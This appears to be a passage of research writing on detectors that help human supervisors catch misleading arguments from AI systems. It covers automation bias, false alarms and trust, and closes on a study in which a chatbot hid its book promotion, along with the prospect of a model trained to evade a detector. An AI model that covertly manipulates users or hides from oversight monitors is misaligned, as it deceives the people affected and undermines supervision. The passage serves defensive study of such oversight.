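A supervisor who trusts a detector may stop checking whatever it doesn't flag. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* cites earlier findings that automated aids can make people do less checking of their own. Its example is a program that tells teachers an essay is "AI content: 87%", a figure that looks precise and authoritative even to people who know such programs make mistakes. A missing flag could have a similar effect if supervisors take it to mean that an argument is sound.

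Suppose a supervisor working alone catches 60% of misleading arguments. They then get a detector that flags half of them, and they investigate every flag properly. If they examine unflagged arguments as carefully as before, they will catch 80% in total. But if they relax and catch only 10% of the unflagged misleading arguments, the total falls to 55%, which is worse than having no detector. This assumes that the detector and the supervisor tend to miss different arguments. If both miss the same ones, even a careful supervisor will gain less.

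In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser that had always been right persuaded more people in the last conversation than one that had been right half the time, and people rated it as less deceptive. A detector that is nearly always right could earn the same kind of trust, which would make its rare misses more dangerous.

False alarms can also mislead supervisors, who may then reject honest advice or learn to ignore the detector. A detector that highlights the suspect passage and explains the flag, as DISARM does, helps the supervisor judge whether the flag is justified. This doesn't help with misses, because the detector highlights nothing for the supervisor to examine.

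A simpler, word-based detector is easier to trust because a person can read the list of phrases it searches for, such as "given your" and "you mentioned", and see exactly why it flagged a reply. But it was only about 63% accurate, while the trained language models, which are much harder to inspect, reached up to 83%.

The most accurate detectors in these tests were small, specialised models, similar to the cheap, narrow ones that Davidson proposed. But the replies they checked were short and concerned simple choices between two options. Finding a misleading step in a long argument about software or AI safety might require a more advanced detector, which would be harder to trust.

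Even a limited detector may help if persuaders have to become less persuasive to avoid it. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide that it was promoting certain books, people became worse at identifying the promoted books, but the share who chose one fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still higher than the 26.8% who chose one when the chatbot only listed the promoted books first. However, the chatbot was following an instruction to be subtle, and one trained against a detector might find ways to stay hidden while losing less of its persuasiveness.
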